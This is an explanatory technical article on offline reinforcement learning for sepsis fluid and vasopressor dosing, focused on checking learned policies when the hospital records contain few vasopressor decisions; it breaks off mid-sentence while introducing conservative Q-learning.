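# Offline reinforcement learning for sepsis fluid and vasopressor dosing: how to check a policy when few patients received a treatment

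## Sepsis treatment as a decision problem learned from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning learns a rule for sequential decisions from past records, without trying anything on new patients. One of its best-known medical uses is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by infection. Over hours and days, clinicians treating sepsis repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Hospitals record these decisions and the patient's outcome, so a computer program can search the records for dosing patterns associated with better survival. However, the records contain far fewer vasopressor decisions than fluid decisions, and the most prominent rule learned this way would have given vasopressors much more often than clinicians did, which makes the rule hard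 to check before anyone uses it.

Sepsis is common and often fatal. In *Sepsis*, Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. This estimate comes from a statistical model rather than a count of patients, and other estimates are much lower.

### Fluids, vasopressors and the 2026 guidelines

Much of the damage in sepsis comes from the body's own response to the infection. Pan and colleagues describe how inflammation widens the blood vessels, makes their lining leak, triggers clotting and injures tissue. Blood pressure falls, and clinicians track it using the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Below roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls along with the pressure. Septic shock is sepsis in which the circulation fails. Its short-term mortality was about 39% across Europe, North America and Australia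 between 2009 and 2019, according to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review by Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026).

Fluid, usually a crystalloid (a solution of salts in water), refills the circulation and gives the heart more to pump. Some of it leaks through the damaged vessel walls, and if too much accumulates, the tissues swell, which can itself impair the organs. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in the current international guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, place most of this harm at volumes above about 50 mL per kilogram of body weight. They also cite an observational study of 612 US hospitals in which patients who received around 4 litres died less often than those who received around 1.6 or 6.1 litres. Clinicians had their own reasons for choosing those volumes, so the study cannot establish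 the right amount, but it is consistent with the view that both too little and too much fluid do harm.

Norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, raises blood pressure faster and more predictably than fluid does. It also tightens the veins, which hold much of the blood in reserve, and so returns more blood to the heart. Hamadtalla and colleagues set out the case that starting it early therefore shortens the time patients spend at low pressure and reduces the fluid they need. But early use may harm patients whose circulation is still underfilled, because tightening half-empty vessels can produce a reassuring pressure reading while flow through the smallest vessels gets worse. Raising the pressure further also has risks. In one trial that Prescott and colleagues describe, patients with a target of 80–85 mm Hg survived no more often than patients with a target of 65–70, and had more atrial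 fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

Doctors normally try fluid before vasopressors because fluid alone quickly restores blood pressure in some patients. Giving these patients a vasopressor would expose them to its risks unnecessarily.

The 2026 guidelines follow that order. For septic shock, or sepsis with signs of poor blood flow to the tissues, the panel suggests at least 30 mL/kg of crystalloid in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient). For low blood pressure caused by sepsis, it suggests giving fluid first, then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. When shock is unstable, clinicians may decide case by case to start both at once. The initial target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg, or 60–65 mm Hg in patients aged 65 and over. Clinicians start with norepinephrine and add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

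The evidence is thin for the recommendations that matter most to a learned dosing rule. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (SCCM, 2026), rates the certainty of evidence as low for the initial 30 mL/kg of fluid and very low for the order in which to give fluid and vasopressors. If a patient still has poor blood flow after the initial fluid, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to giving more. The panel also listed five randomised trials of vasopressor timing as under way, one of which has since reported results. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) found that restricted fluid with early vasopressors gave patients no more days alive and out of hospital by day 90 than more fluid with later vasopressors.

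Because the best doses of fluids and vasopressors are uncertain, clinicians treat similar sepsis patients differently. A program can compare treatments only if this variation exists.

### The AI Clinician

In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), Liu, See and colleagues found 21 papers from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning in intensive care, 16 of them on drug dosing. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best-known system, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It is now a historical system, but later work reused much of its design, so it is a good place to learn the vocabulary.

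Most research on this problem uses MIMIC, a family of public intensive-care databases from one Boston hospital. Komorowski and colleagues used version III (version IV is the successor), which covers 2001 to 2012 and so reflects how one hospital treated sepsis well before the current guidelines. They divided each of 17,083 admissions with sepsis into four-hour windows, covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset.

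A **state** is the patient's condition as the program represents it. Each window had 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became one state. The program then treated any two patients in the same group as interchangeable. This is a strong assumption, and the results can be sensitive to it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned sepsis policies from MIMIC-III with a simpler set of 100 clusters, then reran the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

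In this study, an **action** is the treatment given in one window, recorded as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, with all vasopressors converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Each of these two numbers falls into one of five levels. The lowest level is zero, and the other four are the quartiles of the non-zero doses that clinicians gave. Combining the five fluid levels with the five vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions.

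| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

Cutting at quartiles puts about the same number of records in each non-zero level across the whole database, but not necessarily within a state, where a given vasopressor level may be missing. The grid is also coarse in places that matter to clinicians. The guideline's opening 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient falls in the top fluid level, together with anything else above about half a litre. Each window stores only a total and a maximum, so it can lose the order of treatment, which is what the guideline panel was deciding about. A patient who got fluid first and norepinephrine three hours later looks the same as one who got both at once. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence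 Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

The **reward** is the score the program is designed to maximise. Here it came only at the end of a patient's record, as plus 100 for survival or minus 100 for death. Better blood pressure or urine output along the way earned nothing. The aim was to avoid rewarding improvements in measurements that do not lead to survival. The drawback is that a single outcome has to be used to judge a dozen or more separate decisions.

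A **policy** is a rule that assigns each state a treatment, or a probability for each treatment. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can depend on far more details of the patient. The **behaviour policy** describes how clinicians treated patients, as the probability of each treatment in each state. If clinicians chose moderate fluid and no vasopressor in 40 of the 100 windows for a given state, the behaviour policy assigns that action a probability of 0.4 there. Researchers have to estimate this policy from the records because nobody wrote it down.

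The **value** of a policy is the average total reward that patients would collect if clinicians followed it. To find a policy with a high value, the authors first counted how often patients in each state, after each action, moved to each other state, or to death or discharge. Those counts gave transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ is in state $s'$ four hours later. The worth of an action in a state is then

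$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward on reaching the next state, $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from there under the policy, and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program starts from an arbitrary policy, computes these quantities, switches each state to the action with the highest $Q$, and repeats until nothing changes.

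Sparse records cause errors at the step that picks the action with the highest $Q$. If clinicians took an action in some state only six times and all six patients happened to do well, the action looks excellent. The study left out transitions seen fewer than five times for this sort of reason.

### The benefit the authors claimed

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model from different random splits of the data and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its value. They tested it on a second database with 79,073 admissions to 128 US intensive care units, where they estimated the median value of the learned policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The estimate relied on importance weights, which give recorded patients more or less weight so that the records resemble care under the new policy. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients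 whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, but other researchers soon disputed this comparison.

What would a value of 84.5 mean for patients? Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion. With mortality $m$ and an average of $T$ windows per patient,

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\bigl[100(1-m)-100m\bigr].$$

The records used to build the AI Clinician averaged about 14 windows. With that length and $\gamma = 0.99$, the clinicians' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients in the second database who died in hospital. The learned policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality between 1 and 2%. The conversion is crude, and Komorowski and colleagues never claimed such a figure. Still, it is hard to believe that better dosing of fluid and vasopressors could prevent around nine deaths in ten, which is a good reason to examine how such estimates are made.

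On average, the policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians did. Patients in the second database were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under the policy. In their 2019 reply, the authors explained that most of the extra treatment was at low doses, under 0.22 µg/kg/min, and that it applied to sepsis of any severity, not only to shock. They argued that the system was meant to depart from existing practice, since a program that could only repeat existing habits would be of little use. They also wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

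Their argument is reasonable within limits, but it means the policy's most interesting recommendations are to start a vasopressor in patients who would not get one in ordinary practice.

### Coverage

When a patient's blood pressure is slightly low after one litre of fluid, ordinary practice is to give more fluid and wait. If every such patient in a database got more fluid and none got norepinephrine, the records can show how these patients do on fluid but not how they would have done on norepinephrine, however many patients there are. The data therefore provide no coverage for a policy that starts norepinephrine at this point.

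Coverage is the extent to which the records contain the treatments a policy would give, in the states where it would give them. Statisticians call it overlap or positivity. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, state the minimum condition formally. Write $\pi$ for the new policy, $\mu$ for the behaviour policy and $h$ for the patient's history so far. Then for every treatment $a$,

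$$p_\pi(a \mid h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p_\mu(a \mid h) > 0.$$

Coverage requires that clinicians had some chance of giving any treatment the new policy might choose to a patient with the same history. It therefore depends on both the policy and the records. The same database can cover a policy that adjusts fluid volumes but not one that starts vasopressors early. Matsson and Johansson point out that the extent of overlap is unknown when the behaviour policy is unknown, as it always is with hospital records.

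The condition is also easy to meet, because a probability of one in a thousand satisfies it. In practice, it matters how far above zero the probability is. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence that the policy stays within normal practice, and it does rule out the most unusual recommendations. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians took the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

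The same reply reports a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated as clinicians treat them, using the model's transition probabilities. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the real data. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation followed the clinicians' policy and so mostly tested the parts of the model based on many records. A model could pass this check and be badly wrong about early norepinephrine.

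### Rare treatment, sicker patients and missing reasons

People often run poor coverage together with two other problems that have different remedies.

Rarity by itself leaves too little information to judge a treatment. If clinicians had given early norepinephrine to one in every two hundred patients at random, comparing treated and untreated patients would be unbiased but too imprecise to be of much use, because so few were treated. More records would fix this, provided that clinicians somewhere give the treatment to such patients.

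Confounding by indication arises when sicker patients are more likely to get a drug, so treated patients can die more often even if the treatment helps. Hamadtalla and colleagues describe a Korean registry of 4,456 emergency patients in which the group that got vasopressors early was sicker from the start. Its lactate, a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen, was 5.2 mmol/L against 3.8, and its organ failure score was 8.0 against 6.2. A larger registry would show the same imbalance, only more precisely. Comparing patients of equal severity helps, but even careful adjustment has given conflicting answers. Among the matched analyses in the review, one using MIMIC-IV found lower 28-day mortality with early norepinephrine (30.0% against 37.8%), and another from Korea found higher mortality with early vasopressors (47.7% against 33.6%). The studies defined "early" differently, which explains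 some of the conflict, but the reviewers think confounding by indication is also a plausible cause. Neither of the two randomised trials in the review found a benefit or a harm on its main outcome.

Adjusting for severity also requires some equally sick patients who went without the drug. When there are none, confounding becomes a lack of coverage, and a learning algorithm can arrive at a badly wrong policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment scored poorly, and there were no untreated patients to show that withholding it would be worse.

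Some reasons for treatment are also never recorded in the database. The guideline panel's exception for unstable shock rests on physical examination, including mottled skin and an ashen appearance. A clinician who sees those signs may start norepinephrine at once. A table of vital signs and laboratory results omits them, so the patient will look like one with the same numbers who seemed well enough to wait. In a similar case, critics showed Komorowski and colleagues the record of a patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed near 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while the vasopressor dose hardly changed. Komorowski's group thought that something outside the data most probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the critics' training set.

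No statistical test can show that a database records every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that people who know the disease have to make that judgement. More records of the same kind do not help, because any factor missing from the existing records is also missing from the new ones. An analysis can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether to treat even when the database has excellent coverage, with thousands of treated and untreated patients in every state.

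## Counting how often each treatment was given

A team can find gaps in coverage by counting records before it trains any policy, but it can't find hidden reasons for treatment this way because the database doesn't show them. The result depends heavily on what the team counts. A cohort can include thousands of patients who received a vasopressor and still average less than one record for each combination of vasopressor dose and patient state.

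### From patients to state–action pairs

An invented cohort has 10,000 intensive-care stays, each with 12 four-hour windows. In 2,000 of the stays, clinicians gave a vasopressor for three windows in a row. The treatment options are the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, and there are 700 patient states. For simplicity, the vasopressor windows in this example are spread evenly over dose levels, fluid levels and states.

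| Unit counted (invented cohort) | Number with a vasopressor | Share of all stays or windows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Windows | 6,000 of 120,000 | 5% |
| Windows at one of the four non-zero dose levels | 1,500 | 1.25% |
| Windows at one dose level and one fluid level | 300 | 0.25% |
| Windows with that combination in one state | 0.43 | 0.0004% |

From the first row to the second, the count rises but the share falls, because these patients were on a vasopressor for only a quarter of their stay. The extra windows add less evidence than you would expect from their number, because clinicians started the drug in only 2,000 of the 6,000 windows and continued it in the other 4,000. For a policy that differs from current practice mainly by starting vasopressors in more patients, the relevant count is 2,000. Each later row divides the same 6,000 windows more finely.

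The counts for fluid decisions are very different in the same cohort. The 114,000 windows without a vasopressor include 22,800 at each fluid level, or about 33 in each state.

An even spread is unrealistic because vasopressor windows concentrate in states with low blood pressure, but this concentration helps only a little. If a pair needs more than 20 records to be usable, the 300 windows for one combination can cover at most 14 states, so at most 280 of the 14,000 pairs are usable across all 20 vasopressor combinations. The counts would stay low even with more vasopressor use. Patients in the AI Clinician's second database were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and at that rate the invented cohort would still average only 1.5 windows per combination in each state.

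The count for a pair is

$$N(s,a)=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\,[\,s_{it}=s,\;a_{it}=a\,],$$

the number of windows $t$, over all patients $i$, in which the state was $s$ and the treatment was $a$. It is worth counting distinct patients as well. Twenty-one windows may come from seven patients who each stayed in the same state on the same dose for twelve hours. Each patient lives or dies only once, so the pair rests on seven outcomes.

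Counting by window also gives long stays more weight, which can distort the mix of patients. In the sepsis data that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, patients who died have shorter records than survivors. In the cohort that Sun and Tang (2025) used in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, they have longer ones, averaging 61 hours against 46 for survivors. A team therefore has to check which group has the longer records in its own cohort.

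Counts are even smaller for whole courses of treatment. With 25 options per window, there are 625 possible sequences over two windows and 15,625 over three, more than the number of patients in the invented cohort. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) found that the number of patients sharing a sequence in a MIMIC sepsis cohort fell exponentially with the sequence's length. Longer sequences therefore leave fewer patients for any evaluation method that relies on treatment matching the policy from start to finish.

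### Counts from MIMIC

Full counts for the 25 actions are hard to find in published MIMIC studies. Spear and colleagues describe several actions as drastically underrepresented, yet they put the smallest share at 3% of observations. That seems too high for the full set of 25, because if each of the 20 actions that include a vasopressor made up at least 3% of windows, patients would have been on a vasopressor at least 60% of the time.

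ICU-Sepsis is a simulated environment for comparing learning algorithms. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from the MIMIC-III records of about 17,000 patients, largely following the AI Clinician's design. They treat an action as supported in a state only if clinicians took it there more than 20 times. The AI Clinician's threshold was 5, and they raised it to get more accurate transition probabilities.

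In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) report that the current version of the benchmark has 713 states and 25 actions, which makes 17,825 pairs, and that 2,238 of them (12.6%) are supported. For the other 15,587, the benchmark by default substitutes the average of the state's supported actions. The underlying records contain about 226,000 windows, an average of about 13 per patient. That is nearly twice as many windows as in the invented cohort, but about seven in eight pairs still lack support.

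The total does not show how many of the 2,238 pairs include a vasopressor. Each state has an average of 3.1 supported actions, fewer than the five fluid levels available without a vasopressor, so vasopressor pairs could be a small minority. The percentage also slightly overstates coverage, because Choudhary and colleagues had already removed any state with no supported action.

However, the chance of encountering at least one rare pair grows over a patient's stay. Alif and colleagues calculate that if simulated patients are treated under the estimated clinician policy, 48% get at least one unsupported treatment before the stay ends. Ordinary care therefore often includes a decision that the benchmark has too few records to model.

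Even a supported pair may have too few patients to estimate outcomes precisely. Suppose a pair has 21 windows from 21 different patients, and a fifth of the patients died. The standard error of that mortality is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/21}\approx 0.087$, so a rough 95% interval runs from 3% to 37%. The mortality rates of a useful treatment and a harmful one could both fall inside it. With six patients, the smallest number that passes the older threshold, the interval is nearly twice as wide.

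### Gaps that more records would and would not fill

A pair can be missing from the records by chance. Each state in the invented cohort has about 171 windows. Suppose that in one state, where blood pressure is slightly low, clinicians start norepinephrine 1% of the time. If the windows are independent, the probability that none of the 171 includes a norepinephrine start is $0.99^{171}$, or about 18%. A cohort ten times as large would have about 17 windows in that state with a norepinephrine start, and the chance of finding none would be negligible.

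Suppose instead that the hospital's protocol requires more fluid in that state and every clinician follows it. The probability of norepinephrine is then zero, so even the larger cohort contains no such windows. This second kind of gap is structural, meaning it results from how clinicians practise.

A zero in the table can mean that clinicians never give the treatment in that state, or that they give it rarely and the data happen to include no examples. With no uses in 171 windows, the data are compatible with any true rate up to about 1.7% (the upper 95% limit, roughly $3/n$ for $n$ windows). Ten times as many windows, still with no uses, would lower that limit to about 0.2%, but no amount of data would lower it to zero. To distinguish the two explanations, a team has to look beyond the single pair of state and treatment. If norepinephrine is also missing from every neighbouring state with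 similar blood pressure and lactate, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The team can also check treatment protocols and ask the clinicians whether they would ever treat such a patient that way.

The distinction determines whether waiting for more data makes sense, although even a chance gap can require more data than a team could collect. To raise the average number of windows per vasopressor pair in the invented cohort from 0.43 to 21, a team would need 49 times as many stays, or about 490,000, which is six times the size of the AI Clinician's second database.

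Some researchers generate artificial patients instead. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system with four actions, trained partly on synthetic records because data on vasopressors and fluids were sparse. Synthetic records may make training more stable, but a generator trained on the hospital's records has no information about treatments those records lack. Its output can raise a treatment's count without adding evidence, so counts used to judge coverage should include only real patients.

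### Dose levels and patient states

The simplest way to raise the counts is to group treatments or patients into fewer categories. This table shows the average number of windows per vasopressor option in each state of the invented cohort. The three-action design ignores fluid and distinguishes only between no vasopressor, a lower dose and a higher dose.

| Treatment options | Options with a vasopressor | 700 states | 100 states |
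|---|---|---|---|
| Five fluid × five vasopressor levels | 20 | 0.43 | 3 |
| Three fluid × three vasopressor levels | 6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Three actions | 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Vasopressor or none | 1 | 8.6 | 60 |

Only the last two designs average more than 20, and only with 100 states. Both omit guidance clinicians would want, because neither covers fluid given before the vasopressor, and the three-action design also does not specify how much fluid to give with it.

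When doses are merged into levels, a high count for a level also doesn't mean that every dose in it was given often. *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* (Huang, Cao and Rahmani, 2022) lists the actual doses in each of the usual five levels for 19,633 MIMIC-III patients. The highest vasopressor level runs from 0.45 to 189 µg/kg/min. The upper end is probably a recording error, but even without it the level covers very different treatments. There may be hundreds of records in that level but almost none near the dose a doctor is considering.

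The placement of the cut-points matters as much as their number. Sun and Tang used fixed boundaries chosen for clinical relevance instead of the AI Clinician's quartiles. Their fluid levels for a four-hour window change at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL, which separates the guideline's initial volume from half a litre. With fixed boundaries, however, some levels may hold far fewer records than others.

Having fewer states creates a different problem because each one mixes patients who differ in important ways. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that mixed states biased the learned policies towards inaction. A likely reason is confounding by indication within each state. To address the bias, the study grouped patients by the features most strongly related to treatment and outcome. It also labelled actions without records as unobserved,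 which is better than giving them a score that no records support.

Similar counts can represent different amounts of evidence, because a hundred records spread over many kinds of patient provide less evidence about any one kind than a hundred records from similar patients. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found that high-fluid actions in MIMIC-III had smaller samples and more varied patients than low-fluid ones.

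Clustering also adds some randomness. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of ICU-Sepsis from different random starting points and found no significant differences in their overall properties, but counts for individual pairs could still vary. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned changed greatly when they reran their own clustering. A team that relies on the count for a particular pair should rerun the clustering and check that the count stays similar.

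### Window length

Shorter windows produce more records from the same patients. Suppose that each vasopressor course in the invented cohort lasted exactly twelve hours. One-hour windows would turn the 6,000 vasopressor windows into 24,000, still from 2,000 patients who each started the drug once. Eight-hour windows would leave 4,000, but their share of all windows would rise from 5% to 6.7%, because a window counts as treated even if the drug ran for only half of it. Longer windows also place records in higher dose levels, since each window stores the highest dose reached.

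Sun and Tang list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows. One that tried both one-hour and four-hour windows found that the choice significantly changed the learned policy. Later work has also used shorter windows. For example, *medR* (2026) combines one-hour windows with the usual 25 actions in MIMIC-IV.

To test the effect of this choice, Sun and Tang prepared the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays with windows of one, two, four and eight hours. They kept the 25 actions but scaled the fluid boundaries to the window length. They trained policies for each length with an algorithm that avoids treatments clinicians rarely chose. They then evaluated every policy on test records prepared at all four lengths, converting its doses from one length to another. Survival scored 100 and death 0, so the clinicians' value of 94.09 corresponds to about 6% mortality.

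They also reported the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. The test set had roughly 2,750 stays. These are the results for policies trained and tested at the same window length:

| Window | Effective sample size | Estimated value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) |
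| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) |

With shorter windows, a policy makes more decisions per stay and has more chances to differ from what the clinicians did, so fewer patients received care that resembles the policy. The effective sample size depended on the window length of the test records, almost regardless of the length used in training. For the policy trained on one-hour windows, it was 48 on one-hour records and 341 on eight-hour records. Part of this pattern comes from the selection step, which used higher minimum sample sizes for longer windows. But the gap was also there before selection, when candidate policies reached about 80 at most on one-hour records and more than 350 on eight-hour ones. Lengthening the window can therefore make coverage look several times better even though the number of patients stays the same.

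Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one- and two-hour windows were the best and most stable overall. The evidence for better survival is weak, because in this set of 16 comparisons, 15 of the intervals include the clinicians' own value and the other lies above it by 0.03 points. The ranking of window lengths also changed when Sun and Tang trained with a neural network's estimate of the behaviour policy instead of one based on similar patients. Almost all the policies most often chose no vasopressor and little fluid, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The study does show that a team has to justify its choice of window length, and that effective sample sizes from different window lengths are not comparable.

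### Treatments paired with the wrong state

Counts can also be wrong because of how the state and treatment are matched in time. The usual design summarises a patient's measurements over a window and pairs them with the treatment given in that window, so some of the measurements may come after the treatment started. *Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, addresses this misalignment.

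Vasopressors are especially prone to this error because they act quickly on blood pressure, one of the measurements that defines the state. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 52 mm Hg for the first hour of a four-hour window, and norepinephrine then raises it to 70 for the remaining three. The average for the window is 65.5, just above the guideline target, so the database shows a patient with acceptable pressure who received norepinephrine, when the clinician was actually treating severe hypotension.

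This moves the vasopressor record from the low-pressure state, where the clinician made the decision, to the state with acceptable pressure, where no clinician chose to start the drug. A count can then make early norepinephrine appear to be covered by the data when it is not. The outcome moves with the record, so the deaths of patients in severe shock may count against giving norepinephrine to fairly stable patients.

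Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the state at the end of one window with the treatment in the next, so that the state contains only what a clinician could have known by then. Each stay in the invented cohort would then provide 11 pairs instead of 12, and a vasopressor started in the first window would have no earlier state to pair with. If 500 of the 2,000 courses began in that window, only 1,500 starts would remain. The lost starts would be the earliest, which matter most in a study of early vasopressors.

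Even with the shift, the data do not fully reconstruct the clinician's decision. If a patient's blood pressure collapses one hour into a four-hour window and the clinician reacts at once, the preceding window still shows a stable patient. Shorter windows reduce this delay but also reduce the effective sample size, as Sun and Tang measured.

Testing a policy on held-out records may not expose timing errors, because those records usually went through the same processing. In simulations outside sepsis, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on regular time windows adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied, and that standard retrospective evaluation on similarly processed data could not detect this problem. A team can check timing more directly by using the original timestamps. For each patient's first vasopressor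 dose, the team finds the last blood pressure reading before the dose and the fluid given up to then, and counts how many patients started the drug at each level of pressure and fluid.

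## Restricting the policy to treatments the records support

An ordinary learning algorithm handles an estimate based on one window the same way as one based on a thousand. It then picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is often one of the least reliable. Several methods prevent this by restricting the policy to treatments that clinicians gave often enough to similar patients. Some remove a rare vasopressor dose from the policy's options, some lower its estimated value, and others leave it at the rate clinicians used.

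### How rare treatments come to look best

The AI Clinician calculated $Q$ from estimated transition probabilities. Q-learning, the more common method, works directly from the recorded windows. Each record supplies a state $s$, a treatment $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the algorithm moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

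where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The reward and the next state come from the record. The maximum does not. It ranges over all 25 treatments in the next state, including any that no clinician gave there.

In one state in the invented cohort, the five options without a vasopressor have about 33 windows each. Eight of the vasopressor options have one window each, from eight different patients, and the other twelve have none. If every treatment there gives the same 80% chance of survival, and the program scores each option by the share of its patients who survived, the fluid-only options will score around 80%. Each of the eight vasopressor options will score either 0 or 100%, and the chance that all of them score 0 is $0.2^8$, or about one in 400,000. The highest score therefore nearly always goes to a vasopressor option given to a single patient who survived, although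 no treatment is better than any other.

With survival worth 100 and death worth −100, the true value of this state is 60, but the program uses 100. The update carries the extra 40 points back to the preceding window, multiplied by $\gamma$ and by the chance of reaching this state. If patients in an earlier state always reach this one six windows (one day) later, the estimate for the earlier state is still nearly 38 points too high. Treatments that lead towards the overrated state also look better than they should, so one lucky patient can change the recommendations in states with plenty of records.

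The twelve options without any record cause a different problem. In a table of values, they keep their starting value, usually 0. This is harmless where most patients survive, because the recorded treatments score above 0. Where more than half of the patients die, the recorded treatments score below 0, so an option that nobody tried looks best. A neural network instead estimates the missing values by extrapolating from other states and treatments, and nothing in the records limits how wrong those estimates can be.

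Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. For a fixed policy $\pi$, they define $\epsilon(s,a)$ as the true value minus the value estimated from the records, and show that

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bigl[T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\bigl[r+\gamma \hat V(s')\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

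Here $\hat T$ and $\hat V$ are the transition probabilities and values estimated from the records. The first sum is the error from having too few records of the pair itself, and the second adds the errors from later windows. Individual errors can be positive or negative, but taking a maximum favors the overestimates. A program that learns only from hospital records can't correct these overestimates as a program that can act would, by trying the treatment and observing a poor result.

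The same paper demonstrated the effect with a simulated one-legged robot. Two copies of one algorithm trained on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When trained on a million steps of expert behaviour, the algorithm soon moved to actions unlike the expert's and its value estimates diverged. Records of competent clinical care have the same weakness as the expert data, because they contain few examples of what happens when treatment is badly wrong.

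### Four restrictions and their settings

The simplest remedy is a **minimum count**. The program takes its maximum only over supported actions:

$$\pi(s)=\underset{a:\,N(s,a)>n_{\min}}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a).$$

The same limit has to apply to the maximum inside the update, because if a team filters only the final recommendations, overrated treatments still inflate the values of earlier states. The threshold $n_{\min}$ determines which doses stay. In the invented cohort, each of the 20 vasopressor combinations has 300 windows, so each can exceed a threshold of 20 in at most 14 states, for a total of at most 280 state-treatment pairs. With the AI Clinician's threshold of 5, up to 1,000 of the 14,000 pairs could stay, but some of the added estimates would rest on only six windows.

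**Batch-constrained Q-learning** uses a probability instead of a count. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to problems with a fixed list of actions. Their version first trains a model $\hat\mu$ of the behaviour policy, then keeps only treatments that are common enough relative to the most common one:

$$\pi(s)=\underset{a:\;\hat\mu(a\mid s)/\max_{b}\hat\mu(b\mid s)>\tau}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a).$$

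With $\tau=0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 the policy comes to copy the clinicians' most frequent choice. In the invented cohort, if vasopressor windows are spread evenly, each vasopressor option is 0.013 times as common as each fluid-only option, so any $\tau$ above 0.013 would remove vasopressors from every state.

A relative threshold can also allow a treatment with almost no records. If clinicians gave the most common treatment eight times in a state with few records and some vasopressor dose once, the ratio is 0.125, so the dose passes a threshold of 0.1 even though only one patient received it. The behaviour model can also be wrong, since a neural network can assign a 2% probability to a dose that never appears in that state. A team using this method should still check how many times each treatment was given in each state.

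**Conservative Q-learning** removes nothing. It adds a penalty to the training error, which Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing...*, write in this form:

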